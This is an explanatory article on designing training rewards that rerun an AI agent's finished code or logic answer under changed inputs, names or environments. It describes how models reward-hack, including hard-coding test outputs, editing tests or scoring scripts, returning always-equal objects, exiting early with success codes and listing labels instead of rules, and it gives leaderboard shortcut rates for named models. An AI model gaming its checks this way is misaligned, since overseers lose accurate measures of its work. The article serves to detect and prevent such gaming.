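# Training rewards that rerun an AI agent's solution under changed conditions

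## How a single fixed check comes to reward brittle solutions

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the score usually comes from running the model's code. Someone assembles a set of tests once, and the training system runs the same tests on every attempt. A fixed check is a test suite or grading script that stays the same across attempts. It is inexpensive to run and needs no human judge, but it covers only a few cases, so a program can pass it and still break on other inputs, on another machine, or a month later.

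One remedy is to rerun the finished program under conditions that differ from the original check and base the reward on all the runs. How much this can help depends on what lets incorrect programs earn reward.

### How a test result changes the model

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple reward of this kind in about 25 lines of Python. The function copies a candidate program and its tests into a temporary folder and runs the tests with a three-second limit. It returns 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise, so nothing else about the program affects the reward.

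For agents that work on whole code repositories, the tests usually come from the project's own history. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that takes a merged pull request, a proposed code change that the project accepted, and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. The pipeline then restores the code to its state before the fix and requires the tests to fail on that old code and pass once the fix is in. This shows that the tests can tell one wrong version from one right version, but not that they can catch other wrong versions a model might write. The method is still standard, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, advises designers to base the reward on execution wherever runnable tests exist.

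To turn these ones and zeros into an update, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same task, and GRPO compares each with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, n is the number of rollouts, and Aᵢ is the group-relative advantage. A positive Aᵢ makes every token (word fragment) of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. The older algorithm PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to supply a baseline, while GRPO uses the group's mean reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the combination popular. Its developers took 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions per training step and scored code against predefined test cases. They avoided learned reward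 models for such tasks because models tend to exploit them during large-scale training.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts. Two are correct, one passes by returning hard-coded outputs for the inputs in the test suite, and five fail. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the formula gives the hard-coded program the same advantage as the two correct ones, +1.29, and gives the failing ones −0.77. If a stricter check failed the hard-coded program, its advantage would drop to −0.58 and that of the correct programs would rise to +1.73.

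Hard tasks make this worse. If the program with the listed outputs is the only one of the eight to pass, its advantage is +2.65, because a rare success lies further from the mean. Under the stricter check, all eight rewards would be zero and so would all eight advantages. The model would then learn nothing from the group, which is much better than learning to list outputs. The problem also occurs in practice. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. In 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed a much larger set of extra tests, so all of the positive advantage in those groups went to faulty programs.

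### Errors that come back every time

A check can accept a wrong solution (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). How often these errors happen matters less than whether the check repeats the same error when it runs on the same solution again.

A check's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the program is correct. Let a be the probability that the check accepts a wrong program and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. A wrong program then receives an average reward of a and a correct one receives 1 − b, a difference of J = 1 − a − b. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant part of the reward, so the training signal shrinks in proportion to J but keeps its direction as long as J is positive. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) injected noise of this kind into unit-test rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*,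 a survey of 58 studies, conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, although under a fixed training budget they can also lower the final accuracy.

If a test suite passes a wrong program today, it will pass the same program tomorrow, because neither the program nor the tests have changed. Repeating the test therefore does not average out the error. In effect, training consistently rewards that wrong program on that task.

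In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a deliberately flawed checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", the model began writing Python-like code with made-up results. When it was "Certainly", the model mostly kept doing the arithmetic and put the word in front. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 0.6% for "python" and 64.3% for "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. Random checker errors in the same experiments only delayed learning.

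Those triggers were artificial and easy to hit, and natural gaps in a test suite may be much harder to find. In Zhang's runs, the share of reward that went to false positives did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. The weak tests left existing mistakes uncorrected, but there is no sign that training added new ones. A model can learn something wrong from a persistent error, but whether it does depends on how often it hits the trigger. These runs used small models on short problems, so they are only a mild test of whether that happens.

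### Three ways to pass without solving the task

Special-casing means producing the right result only for the cases in the check. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes agents that open the file of test cases and write code to return the listed outputs. Others copy the answer from a worked example in the problem statement without opening a file. *TestJack* (2026), which covers auditing coding benchmarks, recommends searching the submitted code for constants that also occur in the tests, then changing the suspicious input slightly to see what the program returns.

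Agents often try to pass by overfitting to the visible tests, though this does not always work. *The Verification Horizon* reports such overfitting in 30% of one model's training rollouts, and those rollouts passed less often than average (52% compared with 60%). The lower pass rate may only mean that agents resort to overfitting when they are stuck.

An honest but wrong program looks quite different to a reader, because it attempts the general problem and fails on inputs that no test covers. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that a test suite covers only a fraction of the possible inputs, so such programs can easily pass. An audit that Zhang cites found at least one wrong solution that would pass the tests in 25 to 28.5% of the tasks it examined. Studies of cheating usually leave such programs out. The judging instructions in *Mitigating Reward Hacking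 in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), for example, do not count an ordinary implementation as a hack even if it is wrong or incomplete. The distinction hardly matters for the reward, since both kinds of program wrongly receive a 1.

An agent may tamper with the grader by editing the tests, overwriting the scoring script, returning an object that compares equal to everything, or ending the test process early with a success code.

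A rerun does not help equally against all three:

- Special-casing usually fails at the first fresh input, provided that the change touches whatever the program keys on. A program that recognises a file name will survive new numbers in the same file.
- An honest error shows up only if one of the new conditions happens to hit it. For a rare error that can take hundreds of runs.
- Tampering can survive any number of fresh inputs, because an object that equals everything also equals the new expected answer. Running the submission in a fresh sandbox with untouched tests undoes edits to the grader, but an exploit inside the submitted code comes along with it.

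A rerun also can't catch an agent that looked up the project's real fix and copied it. The copied code is correct, so it should pass under any conditions, and any fault is in how the agent got it. *The Verification Horizon* found this kind of retrieval in about 4% of rollouts, and 72% of those passed.

Extra tests may not be the best way to detect deliberate cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which agents could easily hardcode test cases or edit test files. A language model that judged the agents' work caught the unambiguous cases very well, and held-out tests, which the agent never sees, added little. But a reward also has to deal with honest errors, which a judge looking for cheating would let pass.

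### The general form of a rerun reward

Write y for the finished solution. The training system draws conditions c₁, …, cₖ, which may be new inputs, new names for the same objects, another machine or another date. It runs y unchanged under each of them and records a verdict vᵢ, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then it combines the verdicts:

R(y) = f(v₁, …, vₖ)

The function f might be the product, which makes the reward zero if the solution fails under any condition, or the mean, which makes the reward the share of conditions under which it succeeds. In either case, every correct solution must still succeed under the changed conditions, and each condition must have a source for the right answer, which testers call an oracle. The oracle may be a reference solution or a property that every correct output must have.

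In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) give a model logic puzzles that ask for a rule explaining why some trains go east and others west. A proper answer would be that trains with a red car go east. A shortcut is to list the eastbound trains by name. The researchers check the same answer twice, first on the original puzzle and then on a copy with every train and car renamed. The rule passes both checks, but the list fails on the copy.

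Varying the conditions in which an agent works is different from rerunning its finished solution under changed conditions. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports GRPO training on tool-use tasks in which the agent's observations and available actions are perturbed. This may well produce an agent that copes with disturbance, but if each solution is still tested under only one condition before it is rewarded, a solution that works only under that condition gets the same reward as a sound one. In a rerun, the solution is complete before the conditions change, so the agent cannot adapt to the new ones, and the model does not have to generate anything again.

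The other related approach is to wait and see what happens to the work. A user's next message may accept the result or ask for it to be undone, and *The Verification Horizon* extracts training signals from such replies. This tests the work under real conditions, including ones that no designer would have thought of. However, the signal arrives later and reflects only one history instead of several controlled runs.

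### How many fresh inputs it takes

Suppose a program gives the right answer on a share q of all inputs. If the system draws k inputs independently from that population, the program answers all k correctly with probability qᵏ.

| Share of inputs handled correctly (q) | Survives 3 | Survives 20 | Survives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | under 0.00001 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
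| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

A program that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs therefore passes three fresh ones nearly three times in four. Twenty inputs catch most such programs. If the program is wrong on one input in a hundred, even a hundred fresh inputs fail to catch it more than a third of the time, and catching it with 95% probability takes 299. As a rule of thumb, 95% detection needs about 3/(1 − q) inputs. The row for q = 0.5 covers a simple form of special-casing, in which a program lists the known cases and answers "no" to everything else. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, that program is right half the time, so one fresh input is not enough to catch it reliably.

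None of this applies to repeating the original tests, because a deterministic program that has passed three particular tests will always pass them again. Repetition does help catch programs that fail intermittently, but that is a separate problem. Enlarging the fixed suite helps only partly. With 20 fixed tests drawn at random, a program with q = 0.9 still has a 12% chance of passing them all, and if it does, it receives full reward for the rest of training. Using 20 new inputs at every visit prevents this error from persisting, since the same program then receives an average reward of 0.12, while a correct one receives 1.

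Assuming that inputs are independent can overstate how much they test, though. Twenty similar, ordinary inputs may all miss the empty list or the leap year, in which case they test little more than one input would. Well-chosen edge cases can catch far more failures than random inputs. If Zhang's extra tests, about 105 per problem, were independent random inputs, roughly a third of programs with q = 0.99 would pass them all, but that figure is a poor guide to a suite whose designers looked for failures.

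Adding conditions also raises the chance that the all-or-nothing rule rejects a correct program. If each new condition wrongly rejects a correct solution with probability 0.01, and the errors are independent, only 82% of correct solutions pass all 20 conditions. Zhang audited 2,821 programs from one model that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed only 48% as wrong. In many of the other cases, the extra tests were at fault because they rejected correct code or used inputs that the task did not allow.

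## Choosing what to change and what to keep the same

Any new condition can cause correct programs to be rejected, as the faulty extra tests in Zhang's audit did, so the first decision is which conditions the rerun may change.

A rerun should vary only what the specification leaves free. A specification covers a range of conditions, such as any list of whole numbers or any valid date. A change is specification-preserving if the new condition lies inside that range. Every correct solution must still succeed after such a change, so a failure shows that the program is wrong, whereas a correct program may fail outside the range.

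A condition outside the range can do more harm than a random checking error, because it rejects the same kind of program every time. Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct and such a condition fails two of them. The program that passes gets an advantage of +2.65, and the two rejected ones get −0.38, the same as the five wrong programs. Training then pushes the model towards whatever the passing program happened to do differently, which may be something the task doesn't require.

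### Seven things to vary

Take this task as an example: "Write a program that reads the CSV file named on the command line, with the columns customer, date and amount, and prints each customer's total for the past 30 days, largest total first. It must run on Python 3.11, 3.12 and 3.13." (A CSV file is a plain-text table.)

| What varies | Legitimate change | Illegitimate change |
|---|---|---|
| Input values | Other dates and amounts | The word "twelve" in the amount column |
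| Names and identifiers | New customer names and a new file name | A new heading for the amount column |
| Order and size | Shuffled rows, or 10,000 rows instead of ten | A file too large for the machine's memory |
| Random seed | Another seed for Python's string hashing | Another seed, with tied customers required to keep their order |
| Clock | A date one month later, with new expected totals | A date one month later, with the old expected totals |
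| File layout | The file in another folder, with a space in its path | The file inside a zip archive |
| Dependency versions | Python 3.13 instead of 3.11 | Python 2.7 |

A change can alter the correct output even when the specification stays the same, as in the clock row. Moving the date by a month moves the 30-day window, so the designer needs new totals from an oracle.

In the seed row, the fault is in how the designer compares the outputs. Python picks a new seed for hashing text each time it starts, so a program that keeps customer names in a set may print tied customers in a different order on each run. The task does not specify the order of ties, but a character-by-character comparison would fail a correct program for changing it. The designer can accept any order among ties or generate data without ties.

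The hardest cases are those the task never mentions. Row order isn't mentioned, but any reader would assume it makes no difference. A customer whose only sales are more than 30 days old is less clear, because one programmer would print a total of zero and another would leave the customer out. If two competent programmers following the task statement could produce different results under the new condition, the designer should drop the condition or add a sentence to the prompt that settles it. Adding the sentence is often better, since real users do have such customers, but it has to be there before the model starts work.

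An easy safeguard is to run a known correct solution under every new condition before training. If it fails, the condition or the solution is faulty. Passing is less conclusive, because the solution's author may have shared the designer's unstated assumptions. Several correct solutions by different people are a better test.

Ready-made lists of changes need the same care. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) assembled more than 30 changes to programming prompts, including typos and synonyms in the description, renamed functions and variables, and loops rewritten as equivalent ones. One of the synonym changes replaced "string" with "chain", which is not a word for text in programming. Human annotators judged that over 90% of the changed prompts kept their meaning. That rate is good for a benchmark but weak for a reward, because if one change in ten altered the meaning, and these errors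 were independent, making five changes to each task would spoil 41% of tasks.

*ReCode* also changes the prompt and has the model write a new program each time, so many of its changes do not suit a rerun. It can rename the function `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase` because the model sees the new name before it writes anything. A finished program defines only the old name, so a test that calls the new one would fail every correct solution. *ReCode* also parses the prompt and the reference solution, collects all the function, variable and type names, and protects them from random edits to the description. A designer can use the same method to list the names that a rerun must not change.

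A legitimate change can still miss a wrong solution. For example, shuffling the rows will not catch a program that recognises the file name. It helps to start from a wrong solution that the current check accepts and look for a legitimate change that breaks it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes finding such solutions before training by fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many generated submissions. The weaknesses it covers include checkers that run only the visible tests and checkers that accept printed output as proof of correctness.

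### Renaming the trains

Logic puzzles make it unusually easy to separate what may change from what must stay the same, and the clearest training experiment so far uses them. Its puzzles are the train tasks mentioned earlier, in which a model has to explain why some trains go east and others west. They come from SLR-Bench, a collection of about 19,000 tasks in 20 levels of difficulty that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) generated automatically in *SLR*. Their program picks a hidden rule, creates random trains, labels each one by the rule, and writes a prompt listing the facts and the labels. The model has to find the shortest correct rule and write it in the logic programming language Prolog.

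A test file that the Hugging Face account lukashelff published contains a small case with four trains of one car each. Trains 0 and 2 have a red car and go east, while trains 1 and 3 have a blue car and go west. Here are a genuine rule and a list of labels:

```
Rule:  eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
List:  eastbound(train0). eastbound(train2).
```

Under the rule, a train goes east if it has a red car. The list gives no reason why a train goes east. An extensional check accepts both because it only compares the resulting labels with the given ones.

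For their second check, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car. For example, `train0` might become `t1`, but its car is still red and it still goes east. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing (isomorphic means having the same structure), and count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the one with new names.

This change preserves the specification because the prompt asks for a rule based on what each train is made of, and names such as `train0` don't affect that. The colour words have to stay the same because they describe what a train is made of. If the checker also renamed "red", it would reject the correct rule. As the safeguard described above, the test file also runs the hidden rule of every task in the benchmark's test set through both checks and requires them all to pass.

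New names work better than shuffling the old ones. If the checker only shuffled the four names among the four trains, the list would still be right one time in six. With new names, the list always fails, so a single rerun is enough here. The new names should also be unpredictable, since a model could otherwise list them too.

Renaming does not catch every way of avoiding the problem, as another case in the test file shows:

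```
eastbound(T) :- \+ westbound(T).
```

This rule classifies a train as eastbound if it is not westbound. It passes the original check because the westbound labels are available there. Renaming the trains while leaving the labels readable would not catch it, because the rule doesn't name any train. The second check leaves the labels undefined, so the rule classifies every train as eastbound and fails.

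| Answer | Original check | Renamed check |
|---|---|---|
| East if it has a red car | Pass | Pass |
| List of eastbound trains | Pass | Fail |
| East if not westbound | Pass | Fail |
| East if it has a blue car | Fail | Fail |

Rejecting any answer that is not written as a rule would be simpler and would stop the plain list, but it would miss another kind of answer that Helff and colleagues found GPT-5 giving. These answers were rules whose conditions were just the names of individual cars, such as "the train has car0_1, or it has car1_1", and so on. Running such a rule on renamed trains exposes it without anyone having to define what a proper rule looks like.

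### Two training runs that differ only in the check

To find out whether the weaker check causes the shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained the same model twice, once with rewards from the extensional check and once with rewards from the renamed check. The model was Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model with 7 billion parameters that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Each run followed the standard Olmo 3 training recipe on SLR-Bench tasks and lasted about 500 steps, which took about 48 hours on 64 H100 processors. The highest possible reward was 10, and the researchers recorded the rewards from both checks throughout each run.

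In the run with the extensional check, the two rewards rose together until around step 250, then diverged sharply as the extensional reward kept climbing and the renamed reward levelled off. By the end, the extensional reward was about 3.5 points higher. If every answer earned either 0 or 10, that difference would mean about 35% of answers were shortcuts. In the run with the renamed check, the difference stayed near zero throughout.

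This is good evidence that a weak check can teach a model to use shortcuts, since only the check differed between the runs. In Zhang's results, by contrast, the share of reward that went to wrong programs did not grow. One possible reason is that the shortcut is easier to find here. A list of labels works on every train puzzle and takes no reasoning, while each gap in Zhang's test suites was specific to one problem.

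The result for the renamed check is not very surprising, because a list earns nothing in that run and so training does not reinforce it. The difference between the two rewards can only capture shortcuts that the renamed check rejects. If the model had switched to another shortcut that survives renaming, both rewards would have risen together and the difference would still have been near zero. Ruling that out would require a third check, used only for measurement.

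Helff and colleagues report one run of each kind. The difference between 3.5 points and almost nothing is unlikely to be due to chance, but when the shortcut appeared may well be. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi with a different exploitable checker, a language model acting as judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs. If the train experiment were repeated, the model might find the shortcut at step 100, or not find it within 500 steps.

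### The hacking gap

Helff and colleagues call the difference between the two rewards the hacking gap. In general form, it is the average reward under the check used in training minus the average reward under a stricter check of the same solutions:

G = mean(r_training) − mean(r_strict)

If both checks return 0 or 1 and every solution that passes the stricter check also passes the weaker one, G is the share of solutions that pass only the weaker check.

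The stricter check is necessary because the problem can't be detected from the training log, however complete it is. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a fixed checker that accepts all correct answers. Two situations can have the same model and checker, even though everything the checker accepts is correct in one and some of it is wrong in the other. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same log. An alarm based on the log would therefore go off equally often whether or not there was a problem. They also prove that no correction to the training that relies on the log alone can guarantee fewer wrong accepted answers without giving up correct ones. A person who reads the answers and notices the lists can detect the problem, but only by using knowledge that isn't built into the checker. The renamed check puts one piece of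 that knowledge into a program.

In the train experiment the stricter reward only levelled off, but a second experiment shows that a model can get worse at the task while its training reward is high. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports training the same model against several deliberately weakened checkers for 150 steps, while an exact checker scored every rollout. With one weakened checker, the final reward on 96 held-out tasks was 0.940, but the exact reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667, leaving a gap of 0.273. Another checker, too lenient in a different way, ended at 0.974 against an exact reward of 0.692. Training on the exact reward instead raised it to 0.871 on average over two runs.

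A model that fails every task has a gap of zero, so the stricter reward has to be reported alongside the gap. A large gap does not always mean cheating, because it also includes correct solutions that the stricter check rejects. Such rejections are a serious concern for extra unit tests and much less of one for renaming. A gap that exists before training and stays constant shows that the original check is weak, while a gap that grows during training shows that the model is learning to exploit the weakness.

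### Shortcuts in released models

The renamed check needs only a finished answer, so anyone can apply it to models whose training is secret. AIML-TUDA, the group at the Technical University of Darmstadt that created the benchmark, offers a web tool for checking single answers, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, and supplies both checking programs with the dataset. Its *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* lists results on 1,000 tasks per model. In the table below, the last column is the sum of the first two and shows the score each model would have had under the extensional check alone.

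| Model and reasoning effort | Genuine rules | Shortcuts | Score without renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 0.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 80.8% | 0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high | 79.5% | 8.3% | 87.8% |
| o3 Mini | 62.2% | 14.0% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% | 0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano, medium | 47.0% | 36.8% | 83.8% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | 38.5% | 1.3% | 39.8% |

Without the renamed check, GPT-5 Nano would have scored higher than GPT-5, even though it found a genuine rule in just over half as many tasks. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5 Nano gave a genuine rule 3% of the time and a shortcut 74% of the time.

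Shortcuts are much more common on hard tasks. The models that Helff and colleagues tested took about 40 shortcuts in the easier ten levels and more than 450 in the harder ten. This fits how group-relative advantages work, since a shortcut earns the largest advantage when no other attempt at the task succeeds. But almost all of these shortcuts came from OpenAI's closed models, whose training the researchers could not examine.

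The researchers conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. This fits their counts, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which they class as trained without it, produced none. However, they had to presume the training method for OpenAI's closed models, and the larger leaderboard makes the conclusion look too broad. Of its 56 entries, 30 have no shortcuts, including reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. OpenAI's models, including its open-weight ones, account for about 97% of the shortcuts listed. A narrower explanation seems more likely: some models were trained on weakly checked tasks of this kind and others were not. That would also agree with the controlled experiment, in which both models were trained with reinforcement learning and only the one with the weak check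 learned the shortcut.

The two large OLMo models are the best comparison among released systems because their training is public. OLMo-3 32B produced no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1 32B produced 13 in 1,000. According to the Alignment Forum post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the only difference between them is about three more weeks of reinforcement learning for OLMo-3.1. Longer training may therefore lead to shortcuts, but 13 cases are weak evidence.

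Helff and colleagues also suggest that more reasoning effort leads to more shortcuts. In GPT-5 Mini, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high. The pattern does not hold in general, because the number fell from medium to high effort in two other models on the leaderboard. At the same three levels, the counts were 70, 368 and 325 for GPT-5 Nano and 4, 57 and 11 for the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B.

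### What renaming leaves unchecked

Renaming catches answers that depend on names, but not wrong rules about the trains themselves. If the red cars in the four-train example were also short and the blue ones long, the rule "east if it has a short car" would pass both checks, even if the hidden rule was about colour.

Testing a rule such as "short car" on newly generated trains would break the principle that every correct solution must still pass. The prompt asks for a short rule that fits the listed trains, and "short car" does that as well as "red car". Nothing in the task makes either rule the right one, so a reward that failed "short car" would penalise the model for not guessing that the hidden rule was "red car". It is better to remove the ambiguity from the task, which the SLR generator can do with an option called mirror sampling. This gives each eastbound train a westbound twin that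 is identical except for the facts that the hidden rule uses. If the twin's car is also short but blue, "short car" fails on the original examples.

Programming tasks usually state what the program must compute for every valid input, so a designer can change the input values between runs, which can expose a wrong formula. The designer can also replace customer names, account numbers, file names and folder names, and a program that recognises the test data by any of these will fail. Column headings, status codes and the names of functions that other code calls have to stay the same, just as the colour words do.

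It is unknown how far the training result carries over to such tasks. Helff and colleagues note that they studied one kind of puzzle and trained only a 7-billion-parameter model. Gupta and Joshi classify the renamed check as a task-specific remedy in their survey. They found only seven studies that tested any defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. In the train puzzles, one change removes a shortcut that works on every task, and each puzzle comes with its hidden rule. But a code repository has many possible shortcuts, and often nobody has written down the right answer for a new input.

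## Producing new tests whose expected answers are right

A short script can make new inputs by changing numbers, shuffling lists and lengthening strings, but it is harder to know what a correct program should return for them. If the expected answer is wrong, the test will reject every correct program for as long as it is used, and it may accept a program that makes the same mistake.

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a useful test. Its expected output must match the output of a known correct solution, and the faulty program it targets must fail it. Meeting both is hard for language models. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write such tests. Only 37% of its tests met both conditions, though that was more than twice the share for an earlier model built for the same job. Anyone who uses a model to write tests can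 therefore expect to discard many of them.

### Mutating existing inputs

An older approach randomly changes existing test inputs and runs programs on the new inputs to get the expected answers. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, which describes DeepMind's system for programming contests. They raised or lowered integers and swapped characters in strings, then ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output.

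A manual check of the effect covered one passing solution for each of 50 problems that a model had solved. Of the solutions that passed the original tests, 62% were wrong. With the added tests, and without the problems that still had too few tests, 4% were wrong. However, 46% were wrong or too slow, probably because a small change to a small input seldom produces a large input.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) presents EvalPlus, which added tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. A language model wrote the first inputs, a program mutated them, and a reference solution supplied the expected answers. The new set had about 80 times as many tests, and models' measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Liu and colleagues also found faults in the reference solutions to 18 of the 164 problems. The project similarly extended MBPP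 to make MBPP+, which researchers have since used as a training reward.

### Where the expected answer can come from

The most direct oracle is a reference solution, which the designer runs on the new input to get the expected output. This needs only one trusted solution per task, but that solution may be wrong, as in those 18 problems. It may also include behavior that the task doesn't specify, which then becomes a requirement in the new test.

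*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) compared 873 patches from a coding model's training data with the gold patch, the official fix, for each task. All 873 had passed their tests. When run on inputs written by a language model, 530 of them (61%) behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input, but only 169 (19%) differed on an input that the task described. A reviewing model judged 60 of those 169 to be wrong fixes, 91 to be harmless differences in matters such as ordering or formatting, and 18 to be unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the task description more closely than the gold patch did.

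No person checked these judgements, so the figure of 60 is uncertain. Even so, a reward that required the reference's exact output on every new input would have failed 61% of these patches, many of them without good reason.

Comparing the outputs of several correct solutions can reveal inputs for which the task allows more than one answer. If the outputs differ, either the task leaves the answer open or one of the solutions is wrong, and the designer can drop the input. This is easier for contest problems, which have many accepted solutions online, than for code repositories, which usually have one official fix. The method can also discard the best tests. If one of 30 supposedly correct solutions has a rare bug, the solutions will disagree on the inputs that expose it, and those inputs will be dropped. If every solution makes the same mistake, the designer will keep the input with the wrong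 expected answer.

A test can check a property of the output instead of an exact answer. For instance, a sorting program must return its items in order without losing any. A metamorphic relation is a property that connects the outputs for two inputs, such as the rule that shuffling a list must not change its sum. Someone has to write these rules for each task, and many wrong programs satisfy them.

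Huang, Yu and Wei (2026), in *ACE*, use a property that applies to every task, namely that the program finishes without crashing or running out of time. A language model writes new inputs without expected outputs. If every candidate program fails on an input, the method discards the input as probably invalid. It then scores each program by

s = α · r_tests + (1 − α) · r_new

where r_tests is the share of ordinary tests that the program passes, r_new is the share of new inputs on which it finishes normally, and α sets the balance. The model trains on copies of the best-scoring programs. After five rounds, the share of held-out contest problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved at the first attempt rose from 41.7% to 46.7%. That comparison is with the untrained model, so some of the gain may come from selection on the ordinary tests. Finishing normally says nothing about whether the output is right,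 and a program that lists the expected outputs rarely crashes.

The last oracle compares rollouts and needs no extra material, because GRPO already produces a group of them for each task. If two rollouts return different outputs where only one output is correct, at least one program is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A majority vote identifies the correct output only if correct programs outnumber those that share a wrong answer, and special-cased programs often share one. Disagreement is more useful for finding inputs that need a better oracle, and differential fuzzing can help repair a weak training environment this way.

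### One function under four oracles

Consider this task: "Given a non-empty list of whole numbers, return the difference between the largest and the smallest." There are two visible tests. The list [4, 9, 6] should give 5, and [2, 2] should give 0. One rollout passes both by special-casing:

```python
def spread(xs):
    if xs == [4, 9, 6]:
        return 5
    return 0
```

Suppose the reference solution returns `max(xs) - min(xs)`, or 0 for an empty list. A second correct solution sorts the list and subtracts the first item from the last, so it crashes on an empty list. The designer also writes down some properties: the result is never negative, and it stays the same if one shuffles the list, adds the same number to every item or repeats an item.

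The vote uses four rollouts. Two are the special-cased program above, one is plain `max(xs) - min(xs)`, and one is `xs[1] - xs[0]`, an unintentional error that passes both visible tests. The table shows the verdict on the special-cased program, which returns 0 for all five new inputs.

| New input | Right answer | Reference | Two correct solutions | Properties | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [9, 6, 4] (shuffled) | 5 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
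| [14, 19, 16] (10 added) | 5 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Tie |
| [4, 9, 60] (one number changed) | 56 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| [2, 2, 2] (item repeated) | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| [] (emptied) | None | Pass | Dropped | Dropped | Tie |

If the reward requires success on every input that gets a verdict, the special-cased program earns 0 under the first three oracles and 1 under the vote. The correct program `max(xs) - min(xs)` earns 1 under the two correct solutions and under the properties. But it earns 0 under the vote, because the two special-cased programs outvote it, and 0 under the reference, because it crashes on the empty list.

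The task excludes empty lists, so the fault in that case is in the input. A validator, a small program that checks whether an input obeys the task's constraints, would have removed that input before any oracle ran.

The properties work less well than the table suggests. They catch the special-cased program on the shuffled list only because it returned 5 for the original list. A program that always returned 0 would satisfy every property, and only the visible test would catch it. No relation applies to [4, 9, 60], and 0 passes there because it isn't negative.

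### Writing tests to break particular programs

Random mutation exposes a rare bug only by luck. Several methods from 2026 instead give a language model programs that already pass most tests and ask it for inputs that make those programs fail. The methods differ most in how they obtain the expected answers.

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, rely on the candidate programs themselves. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites existing contest problems into harder ones and drafts about 20 tests for each. Eight open models then write eight solutions each, and the pipeline runs all 64 on every test. It uses the results to build two kinds of prompt, each containing five solutions and asking for 20 more tests:

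- One prompt has the two best solutions and three that disagree as much as possible, and asks for tests that break at least one of the best.
- The other has five solutions with nearly identical results, and asks for tests that some of them pass and others fail.

After three rounds of this, the average problem has 35 tests instead of 11, and the share of candidate solutions that pass has fallen from 43.8% to 31.2%.

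Because the problems are new, the original reference solutions no longer fit them. The model that writes a test also writes its expected answer. The main safeguard is to delete any test that fewer than 10% of the 64 solutions pass, which removes many absurd answers. However, if only five solutions are correct, it also removes every test that only those five pass. A wrong answer stays in if seven solutions share it. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their tests are correct.

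They trained Qwen3-4B on these suites with GRPO and give no reward formula of their own. The model's average benchmark score was 44.8 before training, 46.6 after training on the first set of tests and 49.0 after training on the third-round set. Better tests may not explain all of the 2.4-point gain from the extra rounds, because the third-round data also contain 15% more problems.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, keep the original problems, which come with reference solutions. Their method, RobustTests, has these steps:

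1. A language model writes faulty programs for the problem. The pipeline keeps those that pass some of the original tests but not all, and only one from each group with the same pattern of passes and failures.
2. The model receives batches of these nearly correct programs and writes tests to break them.
3. A validator removes inputs that violate the problem's constraints.
4. The reference solution supplies the expected output, and the pipeline drops any test that no faulty program fails.
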